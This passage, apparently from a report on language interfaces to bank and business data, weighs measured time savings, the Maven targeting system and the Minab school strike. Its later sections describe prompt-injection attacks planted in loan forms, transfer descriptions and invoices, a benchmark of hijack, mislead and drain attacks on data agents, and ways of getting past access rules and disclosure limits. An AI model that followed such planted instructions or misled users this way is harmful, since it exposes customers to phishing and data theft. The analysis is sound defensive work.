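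In an invented example, a bank branch manager wants to know how often the bank refused applicants who had repaid earlier loans on time. No existing report contains the figure, so she would normally ask a data analyst. Her request would wait 240 minutes in a queue, and the analyst would then work on it for 30. With a language interface, she spends 3 minutes asking, including computing time, and 15 reading and checking the answer. One answer in ten fails her check, and she then sends the question to the analyst.

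> Average time = 3 + 15 + 0.10 × (240 + 30) = 45 minutes

| Step | Analyst only (minutes) | Language interface (average minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and computing | under 1 | 3 |
| Reading and checking | under 1 | 15 |
| Waiting for the analyst | 240 | 24 |
| Analyst's work | 30 | 3 |
| **Time to an answer** | **270** | **45** |
| **Staff time** | **30** | **21** |

The manager gets her answer six times sooner on average, but staff time falls by less than a third. The interface mostly removes waiting, and she could have done other work while she waited. It also moves the work from the analyst to her, so she now spends 18 minutes on a question that used to take her one email.

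Her times vary widely around the average. Nine times out of ten she has her answer in 18 minutes, but the tenth time she needs 288 minutes, longer than if she had gone straight to the analyst. If more than 40% of answers failed the check, the interface would use more staff time than it saved. Query writers have exceeded that error rate on unfamiliar questions and private company databases.

### A question for a dashboard

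Now suppose the manager wants to know how many applications her branch refused last month. She can find this figure on the bank's dashboard in 2 minutes. Typing the question into the language interface takes 3 minutes, so the interface is slower even if she accepts the answer unchecked. If she spends 15 minutes checking the answer, the interface takes nine times as long as the dashboard. The quickest check would be to look at the dashboard, which would make asking the interface unnecessary.

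A bank that replaces its dashboards with a language interface could therefore slow down answers to its most common questions. It would do better to keep the dashboards and link to them from the interface.

### What skipping the check costs

The 15-minute check is the easiest step to skip. Suppose 12 of every 100 answers are wrong, and none of the 12 produces an error message. The manager's check catches ten, which she sends to the analyst, and misses two. If she stops checking, her average time falls from 45 minutes to 3, and the interface looks 90 times as fast as the analyst. But she also accepts all 12 wrong answers, six times as many as before.

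For every 100 questions, skipping the check saves 30 hours of staff time (18 minutes per question) and lets through ten more errors. Skipping it is worthwhile only if an undetected error does less harm, on average, than the loss of three hours of staff time. That may be true of a rough figure for an internal meeting, but it is unlikely for a figure the bank uses to change its lending rules.

### Measured times in data analysis

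*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) compared a language interface with hand-written queries. The New York University researchers recruited 20 people who knew SQL and randomly assigned ten to each method. The interface was a commercial product built on GPT-4o, left unnamed at the vendor's request. Everyone answered the same 12 questions from the BIRD test.

People using the interface took an average of 418 seconds per question, compared with 629 for those writing SQL. In the main analysis, the estimated saving was 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 51%. However, the interface group answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for the SQL group. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and part of it comes from one person whose system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that person, the scores were 50% and 64%.

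The interface group worked faster but less accurately than the SQL group, so the two produced correct answers at similar rates, 4.6 an hour with the interface and 4.2 without. The interface group submitted 34 queries with silent errors, or about 2.4 an hour. The SQL group submitted 26 over a much longer total working time, or about 1.2 an hour. For example, when asked how many authors were named Adam, four of the ten interface users submitted a query that also counted people with the surname Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

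These users could read SQL, and the query was on the screen. They may have had little reason to study it, since the researchers paid everyone $100 regardless of accuracy. Haste does not seem to be the main cause of wrong answers, though, because they took longer on average than correct ones. The questions also came with hints naming the relevant columns, so real questions could be harder with either method.

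The result extends beyond one product. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a 1983 pencil-and-paper test in which people also worked faster in English than in SQL. In English, 45% of their queries were essentially correct, compared with 53% in SQL, but the difference was not significant.

### Measured times in security work

Security analysts spend much of their day sorting emails that employees have reported as phishing, most of which are harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts these emails before the analysts see them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the company's own trial of the agent with 167 outside analysts, who each classified 25 emails. One group worked without the agent. Another saw the suspicious emails first, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. A third got the emails in the same order as the second but did not know an agent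 was involved.

According to Bono, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many threats per minute. That figure is partly calculated, and it assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts never look at an email it has cleared, which is how the product works. If the agent catches 80% of threats, 80% of its warnings are correct, and a fifth of all emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and 17% from the verdicts and explanations.

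Across all 25 emails, analysts who had the agent's verdicts took 11% less time per email than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The researchers had given some malicious emails a false verdict of "not malicious" with a believable reason. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts working without the agent missed 17%. A reassuring answer on the screen can therefore make a person's check less effective, even when they spend time on it. If the bank manager missed 46% of the 12 wrong answers rather than 17%, five or six would get through instead of two.

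Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared. But the analysts caught 54% of the threats it had wrongly cleared, and under the product's normal settings they would catch none. The saving is safe only if the agent very rarely clears a threat, and a customer can check this only by having people examine a sample of the cleared emails.

### Measured times in medicine and lending

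Trials with doctors have found small time savings, or none. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five written cases. Help from GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case. The higher scores may well justify the extra time.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial completed by 17 physicians at Kyoto University Hospital. Some wrote documents for simulated patients from scratch, and others corrected drafts by a language model. Correcting a draft took 59 seconds less than writing from scratch for discharge summaries, but the difference was not statistically significant. Correcting a draft took longer for referrals.

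*Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment* reports the largest clear time saving, but it is also the smallest study. A language model helped choose the settings for CT scans and cut working time by 12% for one radiologist and 14% for one trainee. Two people are too few to show how much time others would save.

Results from everyday practice are similarly modest. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* compares how long 17 clinicians spent reading patients' records before and after they received AI summaries, over about 16,000 visits. The average fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds. Eleven clinicians became faster and six slower, and the change was not significant. The study had no comparison group, so something other than the summaries could have caused the change.

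Timed trials of lending decisions are scarce. In the closest one, a loan experiment by He and colleagues, people took far longer with a GPT-4 assistant than with the advice alone.

Waiting for a specialist accounts for 216 of the 225 minutes saved in the branch manager's case, but no one in these studies had to wait for one. The trials therefore cannot show whether an interface turns hours into minutes. A bank can test this itself by recording how long requests now wait for an analyst, since most of the benefit disappears if the wait is only ten minutes.

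### Vendors' claims and users' estimates

Companies such as Radiant Security and Dropzone AI advertise much larger speedups, according to *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated security alerts. A buyer should ask any vendor whether its figure includes the time people spend checking answers and fixing errors, and what the product was compared with.

Users' own estimates are not measurements either. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, 29 Portuguese physicians and medical students rated the time an AI assistant saved them at 4.27 out of 5, but the study did not time them and had no comparison group without the assistant. People's impressions can also be a poor guide to results, as Ipeirotis and Zheng found when positive remarks during a task did not reliably predict a correct answer.

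Some measured times exclude the time people spend checking the model's answer. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* reports that experts needed 33.6 minutes per case and the fastest language model needed 0.71, making it 47 times as fast. If a doctor then spent 15 minutes checking the answer, the whole process would be only about twice as fast as the experts.

### Maven in the war on Iran

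The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, raises the same questions about speed and checking, with lives at stake. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and other software ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit them. Users can then order a strike from the same screen. A large language model lets them ask about the other models' outputs in ordinary language.

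US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven. After three weeks, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers working in parallel can spend longer than that on each. Checking every target for 15 minutes would take 250 hours of work, which 11 people working around the clock could finish within the 24 hours. Much of the checking also happens before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that military bases and other fixed sites usually come from lists compiled over decades, and that reviewers look at them again in the last day or two before a strike.

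Most figures for the time Maven saves come from its users. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that with AI tools, work that used to take hours or days takes seconds, RTÉ reported. In a book by Katrina Manson, cited by CSIS, an anonymous intelligence official said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Neither figure has a published method.

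Military exercises in 2023 and 2024 provide slightly better evidence. An outside assessment found that about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a targeting operation that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates to support this. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

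### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts are higher. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (Defense One, 2026) explains that a fence had separated the two by 2016, but US military intelligence apparently missed the change. An analyst did notice it and wrote a note in 2019, but the note went unseen because the relevant computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder.

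Press reports disagree about how much the software was to blame. In the first weeks, anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable, as Gizmodo reported. Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who compiled the target lists. By September, the emphasis had changed. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly named outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing causes. The headline mentions only the last of these three. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

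In April, Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. In September it said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. In a June interview, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He also said that the military's use of Claude did not break Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision. That may be true, but it leaves open how much time the human had and what information was on the screen.

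Accounts that blame people and accounts that blame reliance on software can both be right. People put the wrong entry in the database years before the war, and a faster system could then lead to a strike based on that entry before anyone questioned it. Defense One argues that the pace exceeded the military's ability to verify its targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target, though he gave no figure.

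More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check a source other than the targeting database, which wrongly listed the site as military. Albergotti notes that an internet search or a comparison with older satellite images could have revealed the school.

### What the language model did

The language model in Maven on the day of the strike was almost certainly Claude. CSIS states that Anthropic's models had powered all of Maven's language features until then, and a senior Pentagon official said the department had depended on a single AI supplier. A version of xAI's Grok now also supports targeting in Maven, according to a court declaration described in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026). Grok was probably added later, since CSIS wrote after the war began that it was still unclear which other companies' models would join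 the system.

Accounts of what Claude did there range from clerical work to choosing targets. Albergotti reports that it scanned and summarised documents. Defense One calls it an add-on that helps the other parts of Maven work together and does not directly recommend targets. CSIS says language models can find patterns in thousands of image detections and help analysts develop possible courses of action. But Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude for "target identification" and for simulating battles. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them.

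Part of this disagreement may come from the word "system". Maven contains other software that can suggest and rank targets, so a report that the system did this does not show that Claude did. "Target identification" is just as vague, since it could mean finding a new target or summarising documents about a known one.

It is not publicly known whether Claude processed any information about the school, or whether anyone who approved the strike relied on its output. The military also has not published how long reviewers spent on each target or how many targets they rejected. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot work out how much of Maven's speed came from doing the same checks faster and how much came from doing fewer checks.

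## Attacks hidden in the data the interface reads

As far as anyone knows, the outdated entry for the school in Minab was a mistake. People can also put misleading text into a database on purpose, and a language interface gives them more reason to do so. If a loan applicant types an instruction into the "purpose of loan" box, a dashboard displays the words and the loan officer can ignore them. A language interface puts the same words in the same text as the bank's instructions, and the language model may follow them. Text in one field can therefore change everything the model writes about the application, whereas a chart would still draw the other fields the same way.

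### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model follows an instruction contained in text it was given as data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which words typed into a form become part of a database command. The attacker may be the user, who types the instruction into the chat (direct prompt injection), or someone who puts it in material that the system later reads while helping another person (indirect prompt injection).

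*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect injection as a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page controls the page's content but has no right to redefine the task of an agent that reads it. Likewise, a loan applicant decides what to write on her form but has no right to tell the bank's software how to answer an officer.

An attacker needs no access to the interface. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only has to place text in a web page, email, document or database record that the system will read. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives the example of an agent that, while summarising a list of products, reads a malicious description in one record and deletes the table.

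The planted text still has to reach the language model. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out that earlier tests often skipped this step, so they showed what happens after a system retrieves the text but not whether the system would retrieve it in response to ordinary questions. In a bank, retrieval is probably a small obstacle, because an officer who asks about an application usually wants the whole file.

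### What an attacker needs to steal data

Willison lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through a language model: the system has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. The last condition is easy to overlook because ordinary features can meet it. If the interface can load images from the web, an image's address can include a customer's account balance, which the attacker's server receives when the image loads. A link that the user clicks works the same way.

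These attacks are common. Willison names 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data reached the attacker. The language models could still follow planted instructions after these fixes.

An attacker needs all three conditions to steal data, but to change an answer, they only need the system to read untrusted content. If an officer's interface can see only one application and cannot send anything out, it will not leak other customers' data, but it can still mislead the officer about that application.

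### From the application form to the officer's screen

If the bank in the loan case uses a narrator and includes the full application in the narrator's prompt, an attack could go as follows.

1. The applicant fills in the form. In the box for the loan's purpose, she adds text intended for the language model, which asks for a favourable description of her application.
2. The bank's software stores the text with the rest of her record. The predictive model does not use that box, so her score is still 0.70.
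3. A loan officer asks why the model advises refusal. The software puts the score, the attributions and the application into one prompt.
4. The language model writes a narrative. If it follows the planted text, it might play down her low account balance or state that the bank has already verified her income.
5. The officer reads this on the bank's own screen and decides whether to overrule the score.

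Every number in the database is still correct, so an audit of the predictive model would find nothing wrong. An automated faithfulness check would catch a narrative that reversed the effect of the account balance, but it could miss the sentence about verified income because that sentence is not about the attributions. The officer might notice the planted text by opening the original form, but the interface is meant to make that step unnecessary.

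A data agent would give the attacker more options. Text in the same box could lead it to query other applicants' records, and if it can also send email or load images, it meets all three of Willison's conditions. A translator like TalkToModel gives the attacker fewer options, because text in a record never reaches its language model.

### A transfer of two cents

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test that demonstrated this kind of attack on the assistant at bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sent a customer €0.02 and planted text in the description of the transfer. The customer then opened the banking app and asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions.

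To answer, the assistant retrieved the transactions, including the attacker's, and passed their descriptions to its language model. The reply contained a fake request, supposedly from the bank, for the customer to confirm their identity. This is phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or money. Phishing usually arrives in an email or text message, which a careful person can distrust, but this request came from the assistant in the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions.

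bunq already had filters against prompt injection. They caught a crude attempt, but missed text that resembled an ordinary payment description. Vissers and Van hamme say the bank has since fixed the problem and that they checked the fix together. The options they discussed included giving the assistant fewer transaction fields and restricting the links in its replies.

This account comes from Blue41, the company that found the flaw. Blue41 sells monitoring software for AI agents, so it benefits from the conclusion that filters are not enough. Neither bunq nor an independent investigator appears to have published an account of the flaw. Blue41 has also published a version of its article that does not name the bank. Neither version includes the number of attempts the attack took or any report that someone used it against a real customer.

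The attacker probably would not have had to wait long for a customer to ask a suitable question. According to bunq's press release *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots*, customers often ask its assistant, Finn, how much they spent on groceries or household expenses. Finn handles 97% of the bank's support interactions. It is unclear from the published accounts of the attack whether Finn was the assistant involved, but any assistant needs transaction records to answer such questions.

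Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes the same route at another bank, which it does not name. The bank's assistant could include program code in its replies, and the bank's website ran that code as if the bank had written it. The researchers planted the code in an invoice and in the references of two one-cent transfers. Payment references cannot contain some of the characters that such code needs, but the language model could restore them. The code could then act within the customer's banking session, and only multi-factor authentication could still prevent it from taking money.

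The evidence is stronger for the invoice attack than for the one using transfers. The invoice attack worked when the user made an ordinary request to add the payee in the document. For the transfers, the researchers repeated some of the instructions in the chat to avoid sending too many test payments through a live system, so the demonstration does not show that the transfers alone would have been enough. Positive Security reported the flaw on 13 July 2026, and the bank acknowledged and fixed it two days later.

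### Flaws in Grafana and Snowflake

Grafana, a widely used program for charting company data, has an AI assistant that can read the records behind the charts. In April 2026, the security firm Noma reported that planted text could make the assistant load an image from an attacker's server and send company data in the image's address. Grafana normally blocks images from other websites, but the function that checks their addresses had a flaw. SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* reports that Grafana Labs confirmed and quickly patched a flaw in how the program displays images.

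Grafana Labs disputes how serious the attack was. Noma said it ran in the background without any action by the user, a claim repeated in CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*. Grafana Labs' security chief said that a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the planted instructions, even after it warned that they were malicious. The company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. If its account is right, the assistant's warning gave the user a good chance to stop the attack, but the faulty image check still made it possible for data to leak.

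Snowflake has confirmed a security flaw in Cortex Code, its AI agent that writes code and works with data stored on its platform. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6442* (2026), an official vulnerability record, states that commands hidden in untrusted content could run on a user's computer without the user's consent. It rates the severity at 8.3 out of 10 and notes that success varies with the language model and from one attempt to the next. PromptArmor, a security firm, showed that an attacker could use the victim's access rights to copy data or delete tables. Snowflake released a fix on 28 February 2026 and published an advisory.

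### 350 attacks on six data agents

These cases prove that attacks are possible, but they are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed, because researchers and vendors choose which cases to publish. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks succeed by running the same ones on several systems.

They consider two kinds of attacker. An outside contributor, such as a data supplier, can add files or records to the database. An employee, or someone using an employee's account, can ask the agent questions. Neither can change the language model, the software, the company's rules or the database system itself. Most of the attacks don't require the two attackers to work together, because an outsider can plant the material and an innocent analyst can trigger the attack with an ordinary question.

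The attackers have three goals: to hijack an agent, mislead it or drain it. A hijacked agent does something its rules forbid, a misled one returns a wrong answer while otherwise working normally, and a drained one wastes computing time or tokens. Wang and colleagues divided these goals into 14 techniques and had a language model write 25 attacks for each, using five templates on five databases, for a total of 350 attacks.

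Four of the six systems are open source: DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA. The other two, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent, are commercial products that the researchers tested in May 2026. BigQuery's agent can run only SQL, so three techniques did not apply to it, which left 275 attacks to test.

A hijack counted as a success if it had any unauthorised effect. An attempt to mislead succeeded if it produced a figure within 10% of the one the attacker wanted, and a drain succeeded if it used at least about five times the tokens or time of normal work. The table shows how often each technique succeeded.

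| Goal | Technique | Databricks | BigQuery | Open-source systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | Database command planted in a field | 0% | 24% | 0–48% |
| Hijack | Program code planted in a field | 0% | – | 16–68% |
| Hijack | Long session that crowds out the security rules | 0% | 24% | 0–64% |
| Hijack | False claim of access rights | 0% | 0% | 24–56% |
| Hijack | Protected data pieced together from permitted questions | 0% | 12% | 8–44% |
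| Hijack | The same, planned by the agent from a single request | 4% | 12% | 20–40% |
| Mislead | False fact or rule in a data field | 24% | 8% | 0–40% |
| Mislead | False content in a file the agent converts | 44% | – | 8–76% |
| Mislead | Document that contradicts the tables | 80% | 84% | 0–100% |
| Mislead | Forged policy that looks newer or fuller | 80% | 88% | 8–68% |
| Drain | Request that leads to a very costly query | 24% | 12% | 4–60% |
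| Drain | Demand to reconcile results from two programs | 40% | – | 12–20% |
| Drain | Many unpromising lines of inquiry | 76% | 16% | 4–68% |
| Drain | Search that goes in circles | 80% | 0% | 0–56% |

These percentages imply that Databricks blocked 149 of 150 hijacking attempts. When it refused, it often cited the rule it was following. But 57 of 100 attempts to mislead it succeeded, as did 55 of 100 attempts to drain it. BigQuery let through 18 of 125 hijacking attempts and 45 of 75 attempts to mislead it, but only 7 of 75 attempts to drain it. Wang and colleagues write that both products remain exposed to most drain techniques, which is fair for Databricks but overstates the problem for BigQuery.

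The lowest open-source figures are also misleading, because many come from DataInterpreter, which often failed to connect to the database. Those low figures reflect its unreliability and should not reassure a buyer. Even so, 9.3% of all hijacking attempts against it reached the host computer, files outside its workspace or the network, the highest share of the four open-source systems. DB-GPT runs its code in a sealed container, and no attack escaped the container.

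### Why false evidence gets through

Suppose a broker submits documents to the bank with clients' loan applications. One document states that a loan is in default after 180 days without payment, while the bank's database uses 90 days. Of 1,000 loans, 60 are more than 90 days late, and 25 of those are more than 180 days late. An analyst who asks the agent for the default rate should get 6%, but she gets 2.5% if the agent uses the broker's definition.

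The agent breaks no rule in this case. It reads documents and applies definitions, which is its job, and nobody has told it whether the broker's document or the database takes priority, so it has no grounds to refuse. A hijack makes the agent do something forbidden, which developers can tell it in advance to refuse. A planted request to export customer records also looks out of place in a note about accounts, whereas a definition of default looks normal in a document about lending.

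The planted material works best where the agent is likely to read it. False facts in column comments and similar fields succeeded in 24% of tests on Databricks and 8% on BigQuery, because, according to Wang and colleagues, agents often do not look at those fields during an ordinary analysis. Documents that contradicted the tables worked much better, although systems differed in which source they followed. DeepAnalyze came within 1% of the attacker's figure in all 25 tests of this technique, while LAMBDA came within 10% in four of 25.

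Misleading an interface is not always easier than hijacking it. In DB-GPT's original version, 41% of hijacks succeeded and 31% of attempts to mislead it did. The two rates are based on different standards of success, and the standard for misleading is stricter in one way, because a wrong answer far from the attacker's target counts as a failure. The large gap at Databricks may therefore reflect how much work the company has put into preventing hijacks. Similar work on handling conflicting evidence might narrow it.

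For a bank, false evidence could also be harder to notice than a hijack. A deleted table soon causes complaints, but a false default rate of 2.5% looks like good news, and the query behind it would pass review by anyone who did not know how the bank defines default.

### Requests that waste resources

Drain attacks also exploit normal behaviour. Analysts want an agent to explore, compare and double-check, and an attacker can ask for so much of this that the agent never finishes. In one example from the study, the agent has to calculate a defect rate in both SQL and Python and make the results match. With 37 defects in 1,000 items, Python returns 0.037, but the SQL version divides two whole numbers, drops the fraction and returns 0. An agent that does not recognise the cause may keep rerunning both calculations.

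The most extreme delays came from single queries. On LAMBDA, attacks using resource-heavy queries took an average of 46 times as long as normal work, and eight ran past the 30-minute limit. In one of these, the agent tried to pair every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another the same size, which makes about 190 trillion pairs. LAMBDA had no way to cancel a running query, so the agent stopped responding for half an hour.

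The definition of a successful drain is fairly loose. A request that requires five times the normal work may be a nuisance on a small database and expensive on a large one. An honest analyst could cause that much work by asking a broad question. The danger is greater when many people share the database, because one runaway query can slow everyone else's work.

### How far the success rates apply

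Each percentage in the table comes from only 25 attacks, all variations on five templates. A rate of 80% could mean that four templates worked on every database and the fifth on none. Wang and colleagues chose the templates to cover different ways of carrying out each technique rather than sampling them at random. The difference between 80% and 88% is therefore not meaningful, but the difference between Databricks' results for hijacking and for conflicting documents is too large to be chance.

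The attacks were weaker than they might be in practice because the researchers finalized all 350 before running them and did not adjust the ones that failed. A real attacker could keep trying and might need only one success.

Other choices made the attacks easier. The researchers gave BigQuery the false evidence as plain text, although in normal use the product might first have to extract it from a file. BigQuery's high rates therefore apply to cases where the agent can already see the evidence. The forged-policy attack also works only if a company stores its policies among the ordinary documents the agent reads, where an outsider's file can pass for a policy. A bank that accepts no outside documents would be much less exposed to the two techniques that worked best.

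The researchers used the commercial products' default settings, so a customer with stricter permissions might block more attacks. They could not measure how far a successful hijack spread inside those products, because the companies do not provide the necessary logs. Both products may have changed since May.

### Changing the language model

To test whether a newer language model would solve these problems, Wang and colleagues ran all 350 attacks on DB-GPT with four different models and the same surrounding software. The table combines their results for each goal.

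| Successful attacks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | 41% | 21% | 21% | 23% |
| Mislead | 31% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Drain | 34% | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| **All** | **36%** | **18%** | **17%** | **17%** |

Wang and colleagues conclude that switching to a different model shifts the risk without removing it, but switching can also reduce the risk considerably. Replacing DeepSeek with any of the other three models halved the number of successful attacks. Those three had nearly the same totals, so choosing between them mostly changes which attacks succeed. Planted program code worked in 48% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 16% with GPT-5.2. A forged policy worked in 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28% with each of the other two.

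Some risks increased when the model changed. Planted database commands succeeded in 24% of tests with DeepSeek but 48% with GPT-5.2. Companies train their models differently, so the models resist different kinds of malicious text. Training does not change the surrounding software, which still puts trusted and untrusted text into the same prompt, does not prioritize some sources over others, and does not limit the resources a query can use.

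A product's software may affect its security as much as its language model does, so a bank cannot judge that security by the model's name. Documents that contradicted the tables misled Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in 8% to 12% of tests on DB-GPT, compared with 80% and 84% for the two commercial products. The comparison is rough because those products may use other language models and present documents to them differently.

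A few attacks worked on all four models. Some of these told the agent to cut off values above a limit and presented this as a legitimate statistical choice. Analysts often cut off values for good reasons, so even a model good at spotting malicious instructions has little cause to refuse. To catch the error, the agent or the analyst would have to check where the instruction came from.

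## Misuse by people who can ask questions

A loan officer or customer with access to the interface can ask directly for information they shouldn't have, whereas an attacker who hides text in a record has to wait for someone else to trigger it. The question may look ordinary, and the person asking may not know that they aren't allowed to have the answer.

### Borrowed privileges

Suppose a loan officer's own account can open only her branch's files. The bank's language interface connects to the database through a separate account, which can read every table because the interface serves every branch. If she asks for the risk scores of applicants at another branch, the language model writes the query and the database runs it with the interface's permissions, so she gets scores that her own account can't open.

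Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, apply the term to language models that can call tools. They point out that the weakness usually lies in the surrounding software, which trusts whatever the model produces. Translators can therefore have the same problem. If a function returns record 38 without checking who requested it, anyone who can name the record can read it.

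Programmers prevent classical SQL injection by keeping what a visitor types separate from the database command. That defence doesn't work when a language model writes the query, because the model turns the user's words into the command. The user types plain English, so a filter that searches the question for SQL finds none. The resulting query is valid SQL that a manager with the right permissions might run every day.

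Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, demonstrated the problem on a test website for job adverts. Its chatbot used GPT-3.5 and a database account that could read and change every table. With the standard instructions of LangChain, a popular toolkit for such chatbots, requests to copy, change or delete data worked in all 30 attempts. The researchers then added two rules to the prompt, one banning changes to the database and the other limiting answers to the user's own records. The rules stopped simple requests, but more misleading messages got round each rule every time. For example, users could read someone else's records by claiming to be that person. The methods for getting round the two rules also worked on the other six language models, including GPT-4.

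Those models are now history, and false claims of access rights never worked on the two commercial data agents that Wang and colleagues tested.

### Access rules in the prompt

A language model can also break access rules when nobody is trying to trick it. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) gave language models ordinary questions about 53 databases, along with the user's job role and a list of what that role may access. The model had to write a query or refuse. It broke the rules if it answered a question it should have refused or its query used forbidden data.

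| Test | Questions the model should refuse | GPT-5 broke the rules | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Snowflake-R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 47% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| BIRD | 65% | 10.5% | 7.7% | 65.1% |
| LiveSQLBench | 76% | 17.8% | 13.3% | 82.0% |

The percentages are shares of all questions. Snowflake's small open model broke the rules about as often as a model that never refused anything. The two commercial models refused most of the requests they should have, but did worse on LiveSQLBench, which simulates work on a company database and includes requests to change data. All three models are older than the best ones available now.

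Many of these violations would not leak anything. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini averaged 194 violations in 1,534 questions, but only 69 of those violations were attempts to read forbidden columns. In nearly all the others, it answered from permitted columns when it should have refused, which is more likely to mislead the user than to expose data.

Hiding the forbidden columns from the language model cut attempts to read them by more than half in three of the five models tested. But GPT-5-mini started guessing the names of the hidden columns, and its attempts rose from 69 to 144.

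*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) explains that a language model has no built-in information about who is asking. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues found that longer and more complex access rules made every system they tested less reliable. This is a problem for a bank, whose rules are likely to be long. Permissions set in the database don't depend on how the language model responds.

### Cumulative disclosure

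Ordinary permissions apply to one query at a time, so they don't stop someone from combining several permitted answers to work out protected information. This is known as cumulative disclosure. Fei and Yang give the example of a user who isn't allowed to see salaries but can see hourly wages and hours worked. Their benchmark does not test for such leaks.

Averages can leak information in the same way. An employer might use a predictive model to score staff on their risk of resigning, and let managers see averages for groups of at least five people but not individual scores. Suppose a manager asks for the mean score of a team of ten and gets 0.42, then asks for the mean without one member, Anna, and gets 0.40. He can calculate that Anna's score is about 0.6 by subtracting the total for the other nine (3.6) from the total for all ten (4.2).

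> Anna's score = (10 × 0.42) − (9 × 0.40) = 4.20 − 3.60 = 0.60

Both answers satisfy the minimum group size, and they would still satisfy it if the employer raised the minimum to nine.

Rounding gives Anna some protection. If the interface rounded both means to two decimal places, her score could be anywhere from about 0.51 to 0.69, which would still show that she is above the team's average. The uncertainty grows with the size of the group, so the same subtraction on a team of 100 would reveal almost nothing. Rounding doesn't protect counts in this way. If the interface reports four people above 0.50 with Anna included and three without her, then Anna scores above 0.50.

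Microsoft warns customers of Viva Insights, which analyses how employees work, that comparing averages for overlapping groups may identify a person. According to Microsoft, the product's reports for senior leaders have had a minimum group size of five. The company also uses other protections, such as adding random noise to results. Culture Amp's *Confidentiality protections in reporting* describes a different method for staff surveys. If a group has only one member, the software hides both that group and the next smallest one, so that nobody can work out the person's answer by subtraction.

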